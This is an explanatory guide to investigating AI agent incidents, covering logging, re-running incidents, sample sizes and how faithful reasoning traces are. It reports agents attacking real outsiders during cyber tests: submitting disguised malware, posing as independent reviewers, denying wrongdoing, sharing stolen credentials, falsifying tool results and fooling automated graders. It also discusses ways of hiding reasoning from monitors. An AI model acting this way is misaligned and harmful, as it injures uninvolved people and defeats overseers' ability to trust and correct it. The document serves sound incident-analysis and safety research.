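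| Entry | Letters | Calculation | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| List drive | 9 | 3 × 0 + 9 = 9 | 09 |
| Read note | 8 | 3 × 9 + 8 = 35 | 35 |
| Measure folders | 14 | 3 × 35 + 14 = 119 | 19 |
| Delete archive | 13 | 3 × 19 + 13 = 70 | 70 |
| Report finished | 14 | 3 × 70 + 14 = 224 | 24 |

If someone later changes "Delete archive" to "Open archive", which has 11 letters, the fourth code becomes 68 and the last becomes 18. Anyone who wrote down the original last code, 24, can tell that the log has changed.

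The forger can also recalculate every later code, so the chain doesn't protect the log unless someone keeps a copy of the final code where the forger can't change it. The firm could email that code to its accountant after each run. The toy rule is easy to cheat, because "Read memo" has as many letters as "Read note" and gives the same code. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code.

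If OpenAI had chained the board's entries and stored the codes elsewhere as they accumulated, METR could have checked whether anyone had altered old messages on 19 July. A chain would not have exposed the falsified tool results, because they were already false when they entered the transcripts and the codes would have matched. A chain also does not reveal an action that the logging software never recorded, such as one in a stretch that a container reset wiped before anyone saved it. To catch either problem, an investigator needs a record from the system the agent acted on, provided the agent did not control that system.

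## Prompts, permissions and environment state, and re-running the incident

An accurate action log can still fit several explanations. In the architecture firm's case, the log shows the agent deleting "archive", and the contractor's ban on questions helps explain why. But the agent could also have run the same command because it had read, in an inaccurate tool description, that deleted folders are kept for 30 days, or because a note saved in its memory during an earlier session listed "archive" as junk. Or its account might have lacked permission to delete "archive-old", leaving "archive" as the only folder it could remove. The firm would have to fix something different in each case.

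In September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models broke into outsiders' systems during cybersecurity tests built by the same partner company. Every prompt stated that the agent had no internet access, but each time a configuration mistake had left a way onto the internet. The circumstances otherwise differed. Claude Opus 4.7's fictional target had nearly the same name as a real company, which the agent found and attacked. When the test shut down an unreleased Anthropic model's target machine after 24 hours, the model began searching elsewhere. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally knocked its target offline and tried to abandon the task, but the command for giving up did not work, and it tried seven more times during the run.

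Anthropic believes that isolating the tests from the internet, as intended, would have prevented the incidents. But isolation would not have repaired the exit command, so the next agent that needed it would still have been stuck.

### What to save at the time

| Record | Why investigators may be unable to rebuild it |
|---|---|
| Exact text sent to the model at each step, after any shortening | The scaffold may keep only the full transcript, and a new summary of it will differ from the old one |
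| System prompt and tool descriptions | Staff edit them, often because of the incident |
| Memory contents | Later sessions overwrite them |
| Model version, reasoning settings and safety filters | Developers replace them |
| Permissions and credentials | Responders revoke them during the clean-up |
| Network access, as tested | The written setting may be wrong |
| Web pages, accounts and files the agent used | Their owners change or delete them |

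The first row matters because shortening a transcript can change what the model does next. Anthropic paused the transcript of the fourth incident at many points and asked Mythos 5, the Anthropic model involved, whether it might be affecting real systems. After the scaffold had shortened the transcript once, the model almost never acknowledged that it might be. Immediately after the second shortening, it did so in about 40 percent of its answers.

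Anthropic also had to work out which of its tests had been online. Its first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that included the Opus 4.6 incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. If each run had begun by checking for internet access and saving the result, Anthropic could have started from a much shorter list. That check would still have missed some cases, because in at least two of the incidents the agent reached the internet indirectly, through a target machine or with credentials it found during the task. A record of traffic leaving the whole test network would cover those too.

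Cleaning up after an incident can also destroy evidence. After the UK incident described below, investigators worked with GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to remove the fake accounts and malicious files the agents had left there. Removing them protects other users, but anyone who wants to examine them later needs copies made beforehand.

### The AI Security Institute's incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks with a flag hidden inside. From 25 to 28 July 2026, agents in tests on two of these ranges took action against people who had nothing to do with the tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in ten of 122 runs across seven models. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

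In the worst case, Mythos 5 searched GitHub for terms related to the test's theme and found an unrelated open-source project. It submitted malicious code disguised as a bug fix, then used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer and vouch for it. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that another GitHub user flagged the malware. The agent denied any wrongdoing, then submitted a new version while claiming to have fixed an honest mistake. The maintainer refused the code. AISI's security staff noticed on 28 July because the agent was sending data through Tor, an anonymity network, and they stopped all the runs within an hour.

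AISI could identify most of the contributing causes from its own settings and prompts, without relying on the agent's reasoning:

- **Network access.** Staff had deliberately left the internet open so that agents could download tools. No agent had to break out of a sandbox.
- **Safety filters.** Staff had switched off the developers' filters against hacking, to measure what the models could do at full strength.
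- **Task prompt.** In a number of runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not solve the task within the intended limits. A reader's summary of the institute's technical report, posted under Schneier's article on the incident, explains that the harder range sometimes came with the other range's instructions.
- **Missing prohibition.** Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet against outsiders or not to deceive people.

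The exact wording helps with the last of these. The institute has published the system prompt, which tells the agent not to give up if its first approach fails and lets it install extra software. A later summary of the task lists what was off limits: the agent's own part of the network, a support network and one monitoring server. The agent's list of forbidden targets therefore covered only machines belonging to the test.

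Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, welcomed the publication of the prompt, since OpenAI and Anthropic had not published the prompts from their incidents. After reading it, he concluded that the agents had found loopholes in the rules without breaking any. The programmer Willison (2026) thought the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given that the institute had combined open internet access with disabled filters.

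The configuration does not fully explain the agent's behavior. AISI notes that in some runs the agent behaved this way even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended. Most of the 122 runs also went as planned, with the internet open throughout.

### Did the agent think the people were real?

After its initial investigation, AISI could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions had real effects. It described the evidence as a "mixed picture".

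The settings could not show whether the agent believed the people it met online were real, because they record only what it could access. The system prompt describes a capture-the-flag competition but does not specify whether such people are real. The reasoning traces contain evidence for both answers. In one extract, quoted by iTnews, the agent decided that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", but it then treated the developers as part of the test. These views are compatible, since competition organisers could put invented developers on a real website. An investigator therefore has to ask separately whether the agent believed that the site, the accounts and the people behind them were real.

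Willison reproduces a diagram from the technical report that labels the agent's reasoning "summarised", so another model may have changed or dropped a hedge in the published extracts. Even the raw trace would show only what the agent wrote about the developers. Investigators can approach the question another way, by testing whether the agent would have stopped with better information.

### How re-running works

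Investigators run the model many times under the recorded conditions to see how often it takes the harmful action. Then they change one factor, repeat the runs and compare the two rates. The runs can begin at the start of the task or at a chosen point in the saved transcript.

A single re-run is weak evidence, because a model's output varies at random and the same starting text can lead to different actions. For example, Anthropic's unreleased model recognised a real company's name late in its run and stopped attacking. When Anthropic restarted it from that point and allowed up to ten more actions, it stopped in only 5.5 percent of the re-runs. Anyone judging the model by the original run alone would have overestimated its restraint.

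Anthropic changed one factor at a time in several of these transcripts:

| Model | What Anthropic added | Share that carried on without it | Share that carried on with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Registration record showing that the company had existed for years | 69 percent | 67 percent |
| Opus 4.7 | Notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 69 percent | 23 percent |
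| Opus 4.7 | Message from the user forbidding access | 69 percent | 0 percent |
| Mythos 5 | Reminder of the task's limits, as the latest message | 100 percent | 10 percent |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three turns earlier | 100 percent | 60 percent |

For Opus 4.7, "carried on" includes browsing the company's public pages, and most of the agents that continued after seeing the notice did nothing worse. Evidence that the agent lacked permission had a large effect, compared with almost none for evidence that the company was real. Opus 4.7 had already written in its reasoning that the company was real, so its mistake was assuming the company had agreed to take part.

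Mythos 5, by contrast, was more likely to say it was on the real internet when it saw signs of this, such as genuine security certificates, but its actions did not change significantly. A line stating outright that the server was live on the public internet did stop it from uploading malware by its original route, but in 22 percent of re-runs it then looked for a simulated place to upload it.

The last two rows of the table give another reason to save the exact text in its original order. The same sentence stopped most of the runs when it came last, but fewer than half when three turns of the agent's own work followed it. A postmortem that records only that "the agent had been told the limits" leaves out the sentence's position, which may have determined whether the agent stopped.

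### The institute re-runs its worst case

In November 2026, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues re-ran the attack on the open-source project (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They took the transcript up to just before the agent submitted its malicious code, summarised it with the evaluation's usual process, and let the model continue from the summary. A simulator with no internet access invented the results of the model's commands, using the original transcript as a guide.

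The summary was itself evidence. It called the real developers "personas" and stated as fact that the project's maintainer was an AI agent. The only basis for this was a Claude settings file in the project, which any programmer who uses Claude might have. An agent continuing from such a summary receives its own earlier guess as established fact.

The researchers replaced this wording with neutral terms, then added clarifications in steps, up to 16. One stated that the developers were outside the authorised targets, and another that an attack would affect real people. They ran 25 samples with no clarifications and 25 more at each step. Mythos 5 prepared or completed an attack in every sample. When they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the count fell to 3 of 25.

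Samples of 25 are small, but this difference is too large to be chance. By the exact method used earlier for METR's samples, the 95 percent interval is 86 to 100 percent for 25 of 25, and 3 to 31 percent for 3 of 25. So the missing prohibition seems to have mattered more than missing information about who the developers were. If correcting that information left the attack rate unchanged, a false belief that the developers were fictional cannot fully explain the attack. The researchers also questioned the model directly in the same conditions, and after about four clarifications it usually answered that the attack was out of bounds and would do harm.

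The experiment has two gaps. It restarts the agent mid-attack, with a fake account already working and a ranked list of next steps in the summary, so it tests whether the agent would stop, not why it began. Because the researchers used neutral wording in every condition, they also did not measure how much the word "personas" had contributed.

Other models were also given the same half-finished attack. Most continued it at least some of the time, but Opus 5.5 never did. However, Opus 5.5 more often mentioned in its reasoning that this might be a test of its conduct, which may partly explain the better result.

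The researchers built 100 other simulated hacking tasks to test whether the July attack was a one-off. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of those runs, compared with 7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for Opus 5.5, so the behaviour was clearly not limited to one transcript. But the 60 percent is not a reliable estimate of how often it happens elsewhere, because each simulated task began with a long record of failed attempts, which probably raised the rate. In July, Mythos 5 took an unsanctioned action of any kind in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21 percent.

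### Impossible tasks and the production scaffold

The AISI agents with the faulty prompt faced a task that looked impossible. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026), which compares incident reports from several developers, notes impossible or misconfigured tasks in both AISI's and OpenAI's incidents.

In its figures on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reports that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22 percent, have never been solved by any model. Those 198 account for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700 (93/198 compared with 7/700).

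The association is strong, but it doesn't show that impossibility is the cause. Some of the 198 tasks may be solvable but very hard. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board, and an agent with an impossible task has good reason to use all its time. The time spent might therefore matter as much as whether the task is solvable. Investigators could separate the two by re-running solvable and unsolvable tasks with the same time limit.

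Anthropic tried a related change on its unreleased model, the one whose target had shut down. It added an instruction that let the model end the task without penalty if the test environment had failed. The model was restarted from the point where it found the target gone, and it took this option every time, within four turns. In that case, at least, an impossible task led to an attack partly because the model had no acceptable way to stop.

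After the incident, OpenAI also built a test of how often agents working on ExploitGym break into infrastructure outside their task. It writes that the rate "can drop over 100x" when it replaces the sparse system prompt it uses for research models with the prompt and scaffold its customers get. If that holds up, the research setup was a major contributing cause, and the same model could be far safer in a product.

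OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and its use of "can" suggests that the reported drop is the best case. Its report attributes the result to the ChatGPT scaffold in one place and to Codex, its coding agent, in another. The comparison also changes the prompt and the scaffold together. The Codex prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds, so a few sentences in that prompt might account for most of the drop. Testing the prompt alone would show whether they do.

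### How many runs are enough

Investigators who re-run an incident and see nothing go wrong may not have run it enough times. If a behaviour occurs with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of missing it in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The institute saw unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, so p is about 0.082. At that rate, investigators need about 35 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one unsanctioned action, because 0.918³⁵ is about 0.05.

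That figure treats seven models as though they were one. The counts that AISI gives for its two main models allow a better calculation:

| Models | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95 percent interval | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 10 of 122 | 8 percent | 4 to 15 percent | About 35 |
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21 percent | 10 to 36 percent | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 3 percent | 0.1 to 15 percent | 104 |
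| The other five | 0 of 44 | 0 percent | 0 to 8 percent | Unknown |

Thirty-five runs would be more than enough to reproduce the behavior with Mythos 5, but with GPT-5.6 Sol there would still be a 36 percent chance that the behavior never appeared, and an investigator might wrongly clear the model. The pooled rate describes only the mixture of models that the institute happened to run that week. It also combines results from two ranges and from both correct and faulty prompts.

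The runs were not fully independent either. iTnews reports that one Mythos 5 agent published its GitHub login so that other agents on the same test could use it. Later agents picked up accounts and files left for them. A re-run that starts without those leftovers could produce a lower rate even if the model has not changed.

Even so, the institute's figures are better than most, because its staff reviewed all 122 runs. Postmortems usually have no total number of runs to compare incidents against. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* points out that a report written after the harm records the attempt that succeeded, so a collection of such reports cannot show how often attempts occur.

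Rare behaviour can take many long runs to reproduce. The attack on the open-source project occurred in one of Mythos 5's 43 runs. At that rate, investigators would need 128 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it again, and the original run lasted about 34 hours. Restarting just before the harmful step takes much less time, but it assumes that the agent has already reached that point.

Proving that a fix works can take even more runs. If agents broke into outside infrastructure in half of OpenAI's baseline runs, a 100-fold drop would bring the rate to 0.5 percent. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate was that low would take about 600 runs without a break-in. OpenAI's report gives neither the baseline rate nor the number of runs.

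Re-runs from the same point in a transcript also share whatever was unusual about that transcript. Anthropic warns that such samples are closely correlated, so adding more of them improves precision little. It is better to spread the same number of re-runs over several starting points, or over many scenarios, as the institute did with its 100 tasks.

### Conditions that cannot be restored

Re-running an incident cannot restore the outside world as it was. The GitHub accounts that the agents created no longer exist, and nobody could responsibly let Mythos 5 attack the same developer again. Both the institute and Anthropic used AI models to simulate the replies from outside services, and the agents sometimes noticed. GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, recognized the simulation so often that Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their main analysis of the incident. This is a problem when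 the question is whether an agent would have acted differently had it known that its targets were real, because the targets in the re-run are not real and an agent may correctly work that out.

The model may be unavailable as well. Outside investigators can re-run the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack only if OpenAI keeps a copy and gives them access. A newer model is a poor substitute, because Anthropic found that its models responded very differently when restarted from the same point in a transcript. Even if customers can use the model, its safety filters may block the re-run. AISI could switch them off because the developers trust it as a testing partner, but an outsider with the full transcript and the exact prompt would still be testing a different system.

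## What a reasoning trace can show about why an agent acted

METR could not re-run the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers had no access either. To find out why the agents acted as they did, METR had to read their reasoning traces and compare them with what the agents then did.

A trace can help to answer three questions, but it is much better evidence for some than for others.

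| Question | In the folder case | How to check the trace | Harm from doubts about faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| What had the agent noticed? | The office manager's request for a check | Find the request in an earlier tool result | Small, if the agent wrote about it |
| What plan was it following? | Delete "archive" without asking | Compare the plan with the next commands | Moderate |
| What caused its choice? | The ban on questions | Change the suspected cause and re-run | Severe |

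If the agent writes that the office manager wanted a check first, it must have read her note. A stated plan predicts the next few commands, so the action log will confirm or contradict it. The log can't test a stated cause in this way, because an agent that would have deleted the folder whatever its instructions said could still write that the instructions ruled out questions, and every record of the run would look the same as if the instructions had been the cause.

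Researchers often overlook this gap. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought also treat it as a way to interpret the model.

### The hint experiments

Most of the evidence on faithfulness comes from experiments that plant a cause and then check whether the model mentions it. Turpin and colleagues published an early experiment of this kind in 2023, before today's reasoning models existed. Young (2026) explains in *Lie to Me* that Turpin's team added features to prompts that pushed models towards particular answers, such as a suggestion credited to an expert. The answers shifted, but the written reasoning did not mention the added features.

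Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the method to models that reason before they answer. The researchers added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint had changed the answer:

acknowledgement rate = (answers changed to match the hint, where the trace mentions it) ÷ (all answers changed to match the hint)

Suppose a model answers 200 questions and a hint moves 80 of its answers to the hinted option. If the traces mention the hint in 20 of those 80 cases, the rate is 25 percent. The other 120 answers don't count, because the hint had no visible effect on them.

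According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25 percent and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 39 percent. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that included it, so a long trace may still be incomplete. Anthropic also looked at models that had learned in training to exploit hints for reward. The exploit appeared in their traces less than 2 percent of the time.

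Some of these rates may be too low, because a model can also change its answer by luck. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) describes running Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 difficult science questions without hints. The model got 52 questions wrong the first time and 16 of those right the second time. In a test that adds a hint to the second run, those 16 changes would look like hidden use of the hint. Anthropic's later study corrected for random guessing among all the options, but not for a model that rules out two options and guesses between the rest. METR also found that scores depended on how the prompt presented the hint.

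*CRoS* (October 2026) makes it unlikely that a model reaches the hinted answer by guessing. It uses open-ended questions, keeps only those the model answers correctly without a hint, and then adds hints that point to wrong answers. An AI judge decides whether the trace acknowledges the hint's influence.

### Rates for newer models

Young tested Anthropic's six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases.

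| Test | Model | Acknowledgement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25 percent |
| Anthropic, 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 39 percent |
| Young, 2026, lowest | Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7 percent |
| Young, 2026, highest | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9 percent |

A model's training method predicted its score better than its size did. Scores also varied with the kind of hint. When the prompt suggested an answer for the models to agree with, they acknowledged the suggestion 53.9 percent of the time.

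Small differences in score between models mean little, because scores also depend on the scoring method. In earlier work, Young applied three scoring methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. On hints that invited agreement, two of the methods agreed with each other barely more often than chance.

These results don't give an investigator an acknowledgement rate for the models in recent incidents. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* defends the method, but it quotes the system card released with Claude Opus 4, in which Anthropic says the model uses such hints "substantially less frequently" than its predecessors. If a model ignores the hints, few of its answers change, so there are few cases to score. Neither OpenAI nor METR gives an acknowledgement rate for the research model in the Hugging Face attack, and an investigator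 can't assume its rate was close to that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet or the best model in Young's test.

### When the task requires written reasoning

A language model generates text one token at a time and can do only a limited amount of computation before each token. That is enough to use a simple hint such as "the answer is A" without mentioning it in the trace. For a longer calculation, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so the trace becomes part of the calculation.

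METR tested whether this makes traces more informative. The experiment used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B, and had four steps.

1. Collect 199 hard maths problems with whole-number answers. For each model, keep only the problems it fails in all of ten attempts.
2. Add a clue to the answer. Some of the 131 clues stated it outright. Others required work, such as counting the characters in a sentence and adding 4,002.
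3. Measure how often the model can solve each clue when it has to answer at once, with no written reasoning.
4. Give the model the problem and the clue together, and examine the trace whenever it gets the answer right.

METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without writing out their reasoning. It found three in which the trace plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the steps of working it out. Even those three may be misclassified, since the model could have solved the original problem without using the clue.

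This result depends on a generous definition of faithfulness. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. METR counts that trace as faithful in the relaxed sense because it shows the arithmetic, even though the story about the dream is false. Under a strict definition that requires the model to admit using the clue, the models were unreliable even on complex clues. An investigator should therefore give more weight to the reasoning steps in a trace than to the agent's description of them.

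METR also had OpenAI's o3 model judge from the trace whether the agent had used a clue, without showing o3 the clue. O3 caught 99.3 percent of the runs that used one and cleared 96.2 percent of those that did not. Professional testers then spent 119 hours on prompts meant to disguise the agent's reasoning. One prompt had the agent talk like a caveman and claim that its numbers came from trees and stars. The agent often still wrote out the arithmetic, and the testers never got such runs past o3.

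Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in parallel work. A follow-up paper, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025), measured the legibility and coverage of traces on difficult questions. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the trace contains every step needed to reach the answer. Five leading models of the time scored at least 97 percent on legibility and at least 95 percent on coverage.

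Neither study closely resembles an incident. METR used unusual prompts to make the models rely on the clues, and says that clue use is a strained stand-in for dangerous behaviour. Emmons and colleagues scored only correct answers, because a model can get confused on a hard task and produce a muddled trace. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had impossible tasks, so their traces come from the kind of run that Emmons and colleagues did not score.

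The main finding is still useful, but it applies to some parts of an incident more than others. Breaking into a company's servers takes many steps of reasoning, so the agents' plans should appear in their traces. Choosing to join an attack already under way may take almost no reasoning, so the same trace can show clearly how an agent carried out the attack but reveal little about why it joined.

### What makes a trace less informative

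If developers reward a model for traces that look acceptable, it may learn to leave incriminating reasoning out of them while still misbehaving, and METR cites research in which this happened. METR notes that OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, which may be why the Hugging Face agents showed no sign of trying to disguise theirs. Investigators should ask the developer whether any reward depended on the content of the trace. Even if none did, the trace may still omit relevant reasoning, since Anthropic's models did not disclose that they had exploited hints after training that rewarded only results.

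Compressed or odd language makes a trace hard to interpret even when the model has hidden nothing. The Hugging Face agents wrote in clipped fragments, and METR put angle brackets around parts of its paraphrases where it wasn't sure what an agent had meant. One agent had worked out how to run one command while appearing to run another. METR left out the agent's reasoning about whether this would fool the scorer because the investigators were too unsure how to read it. Quotes in a postmortem therefore tend to come from passages that investigators could understand, which may make the agents look clearer about their aims than they were.

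An agent that suspects it is being tested may behave differently, and it may not write the suspicion down. According to METR, subtle changes in behaviour under evaluation are simple enough to leave no sign in the trace. Some models do mention the suspicion, as Opus 5.5 did in the re-runs of the UK institute's worst case. But a trace that never mentions a test doesn't show that the agent believed the situation was real. The Hugging Face agents knew that a scorer would mark them, and much of their stated reasoning was about the scorer, so their reasons may not apply to a model doing ordinary work.

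Summaries remove information, such as hedges, that the investigator cannot recover. Emmons and colleagues scored only raw traces, so their high figures don't cover summaries. In Young's study, a keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the traces but only 28.6 percent of the final answers, which suggests how much a reader can miss by seeing only polished text. A final answer is not a summary of the trace, but a deployer without the raw trace may have little else to read.

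### Resampling from a chosen sentence

Investigators who have the raw trace and the original model can test whether a particular sentence in the trace affected what the agent did. With both, the architecture firm could test whether its agent deleted the folder partly because it had written "the instructions rule out questions".

1. Keep the transcript up to and including that sentence, and have the model continue from there 50 times.
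2. Cut the transcript just before the sentence and have the model write a new one. Keep 50 runs in which the new sentence makes a different point, and let them continue.
3. Compare how often the agent deletes "archive" in the two sets.

If the agent deletes the folder in 45 of 50 runs with the sentence and 20 of 50 without it, the rates are 90 and 40 percent. The difference is 50 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 34 to 66.

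The comparison is fair because both sets of runs have identical text up to the replaced sentence. A language model draws each next word at random, with probabilities that depend on the preceding text, so the two sets initially differ only in that sentence. Having the model write the replacement is better than writing one by hand, because a model may behave oddly after a sentence it would never have produced.

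A gap can understate the importance of the idea, because the agent may leave out the ban on questions at the cut and come back to it two lines later. Some of the comparison runs then contain the same thought. Discarding those runs makes the comparison less fair, because the runs that remain may differ in other ways too.

If there is no gap, the sentence probably made little difference, but the contractor's instruction may still have caused the deletion. The system prompt could have determined the model's choice before the model wrote the trace, which then only recorded that choice. To test the instruction, the firm has to remove it from the prompt and run the task again.

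A large gap also doesn't mean that the sentence was true. If the agent had wrongly written that the office manager's note was about a different folder, that sentence could have raised the deletion rate just as much.

Lanham and colleagues ran an early version of this kind of test at Anthropic. As Young describes it, they cut traces short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased the text, then checked whether the model's answer changed. The answer depended on the trace much more in some tasks than in others, so an investigator has to repeat the test for each incident.

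Most deployers can't test which of an agent's stated reasons made a difference to its actions, because they have only a summary or an encrypted copy of the trace. METR had the raw traces from the Hugging Face attack, but it couldn't run this test either because it didn't have the research model.

### What the Hugging Face agents wrote

The traces are strong evidence that many agents knew the attack was outside their task. METR searched 10 to 30 transcripts for signs of this and found that agents often wrote that what they were doing was unintended. It found no agent that had concluded the attack was part of the task. The sample is small, but most of these agents probably did not misunderstand the task. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* had described the same pattern in earlier models, which cheated despite knowing that it went against the user's intentions.

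Writing this down rarely changed what the agents did. One agent called the activity malicious and stayed out. Another avoided using a key that could have deleted Hugging Face's machines, but kept using stolen logins. A third found email credentials and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset. It asked the message board first, and apparently dropped the idea after another agent objected that this was social engineering (tricking a person into giving access). That is the closest thing in the report to a visible cause, but it is a single case with nothing to compare it to.

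The traces also explain otherwise puzzling behaviour, such as why agents that could already calculate the correct flag kept working for days. They took their mistaken belief about the scorer so seriously that some warned newcomers not to look at the calculated flag, in case seeing it disqualified them. OpenAI found that the models were "highly explicit" in their traces about deceiving the automated graders, but found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers.

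The evidence on why agents joined the attack is weaker. When GPT-5.6 Sol classified 100 of the agents for METR, it also tagged each one with every reason it found in that agent's traces, so an agent could have several tags. The investigators again did little checking.

| Reason found in the trace | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
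| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The top two tags were applied to 97 and 89 of the 100 agents, so at least 86 agents had both. The tags therefore can't show which of the two mattered more. The finding that about 60 percent were mainly interested in the scorer comes from a separate judgement by the same model, and METR believes the two motives were often hard to tell apart. An agent might want records of other runs because they could reveal how the scorer worked.

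The table also covers only agents that joined after the attack had begun. The search for Hugging Face logins started two days earlier, when the agent that had set up the message board wrote that a restricted dataset of another model's test runs might be useful. The agent that first ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers gave an even vaguer reason, writing that hidden logs "could have novel exploration" even if every earlier attempt had failed. METR observes that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them, so a postmortem that gave them all one definite motive would claim more than the evidence supports.

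Some agents wrote that they were helping their peers, and took risks that seem to support this. One gave up a large remaining budget to run an experiment for the others. But it also wrote that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero", because it believed the scorer would disqualify it. It thought it had little to lose, so the sacrifice is weaker evidence of generosity than it would otherwise be.

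Most of the agents ran on the same model, and they had all been reading the same message board, so 100 similar traces are not 100 independent pieces of evidence. A reason that appears in many of them may be a phrase that spread among the agents.

The three to six agents that considered alerting a human account for less than half a percent of METR's transcripts. Some wrote that reporting wasn't their task, or that there was no user to notify. Others posted their concerns on the message board. These reasons could reflect the setup as well as the model, so investigators should check whether the prompt gave agents any way to report a problem.

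### Admissions and silence

Courts give extra weight to a statement that harms the person who made it, because people seldom invent such things about themselves. That reasoning assumes a speaker who expects an audience and has something to lose, so it may not apply to an agent that writes "this is out of scope" in its trace. The Hugging Face agents went to great lengths to falsify their tool calls but apparently made no effort to falsify their reasoning. One trace includes the question of whether the agent's thoughts were logged. If the agents didn't expect the scorer to read their traces, they had nothing to lose by making these admissions.

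A model can easily use a fact without mentioning it in its reasoning trace, but it is much less likely to describe a specific fact that it never took in. A mention is therefore much stronger evidence that the model took in a fact than an omission is that it didn't.

Let *a* be the chance that a trace mentions a factor that influenced the agent, and *b* the chance that it mentions one that did not. A mention multiplies the odds that the factor influenced the agent by *a*/*b*, and the lack of one multiplies them by (1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*). The table starts from even odds, and its top two rows assume that *b* is 1 percent because the hint experiments don't give a value for it.

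| Evidence | *a* | *b* | Chance the factor mattered, after a mention | After silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, simple hints | 25 percent | 1 percent | 96 percent | 43 percent |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, simple hints | 89.9 percent | 1 percent | 99 percent | 9 percent |
| METR's detector, reading the whole trace | 99.3 percent | 3.8 percent | 96 percent | 0.7 percent |

In the last row, "mention" means that the detector flagged the trace. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no mention barely changes the estimate, while a mention brings it close to certainty. With the detector, both a mention and its absence are strong evidence.

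The 1 percent figure is the weakest assumption, because models may habitually mention anything that looks harmful, whether or not it affects what they do. Young reports that Cornish and Rogers found signs of this in DeepSeek-R1. On 445 logic puzzles, it acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. If a model like Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned irrelevant factors 10 percent of the time, a mention would raise the chance that the factor affected its action from 50 percent to only 71 percent.

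An admission in a reasoning trace is therefore good evidence that the agent noticed something, but weaker evidence that the agent considered it when deciding what to do. The model might write "out of scope" whenever it sees another company's servers, which would be consistent with how rarely the remark changed what the agents did.

How much an omission from a reasoning trace shows depends on what is missing. The record of tool calls is enough to establish that no agent in the set alerted a human, because sending a warning would have taken a tool call. Three to six agents wrote about alerting someone, but more may have considered it without writing it down. A long secret plan to deceive OpenAI's staff would have needed written reasoning, so its absence from the traces is stronger evidence that there was no such plan, provided that the searches were good enough to find one.

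### Wording a finding

A postmortem should claim no more than its evidence supports, and the choice of verb often decides that.

| Evidence | Supported wording | Wording to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence in the raw trace | "The agent wrote that the attack was out of scope" | "The agent felt guilty" |
| A sentence in a summary | "A summary of the agent's reasoning mentions the warning" | "The agent wrote that…" |
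| A stated plan and matching commands | "The agent planned to delete the folder and did so" | "The agent wanted the contracts gone" |
| A stated plan and no matching command | "The agent wrote that it would run the experiment" | "The agent ran the experiment" |
| A stated reason, untested | "The agent gave the ban on questions as its reason" | "The agent deleted the folder because of the ban" |
| A sentence in the trace that changed the result when resampled | "Replacing the sentence about the ban cut deletions from 90 to 40 percent" | "The ban was the cause" |
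| No mention in the traces | "We found no agent that wrote about this in 1,300 transcripts" | "No agent thought of this" |

The fourth row comes from a real case. METR describes an agent that wrote that it would keep a promise to take down its own target program, but METR could not confirm whether the agent did.

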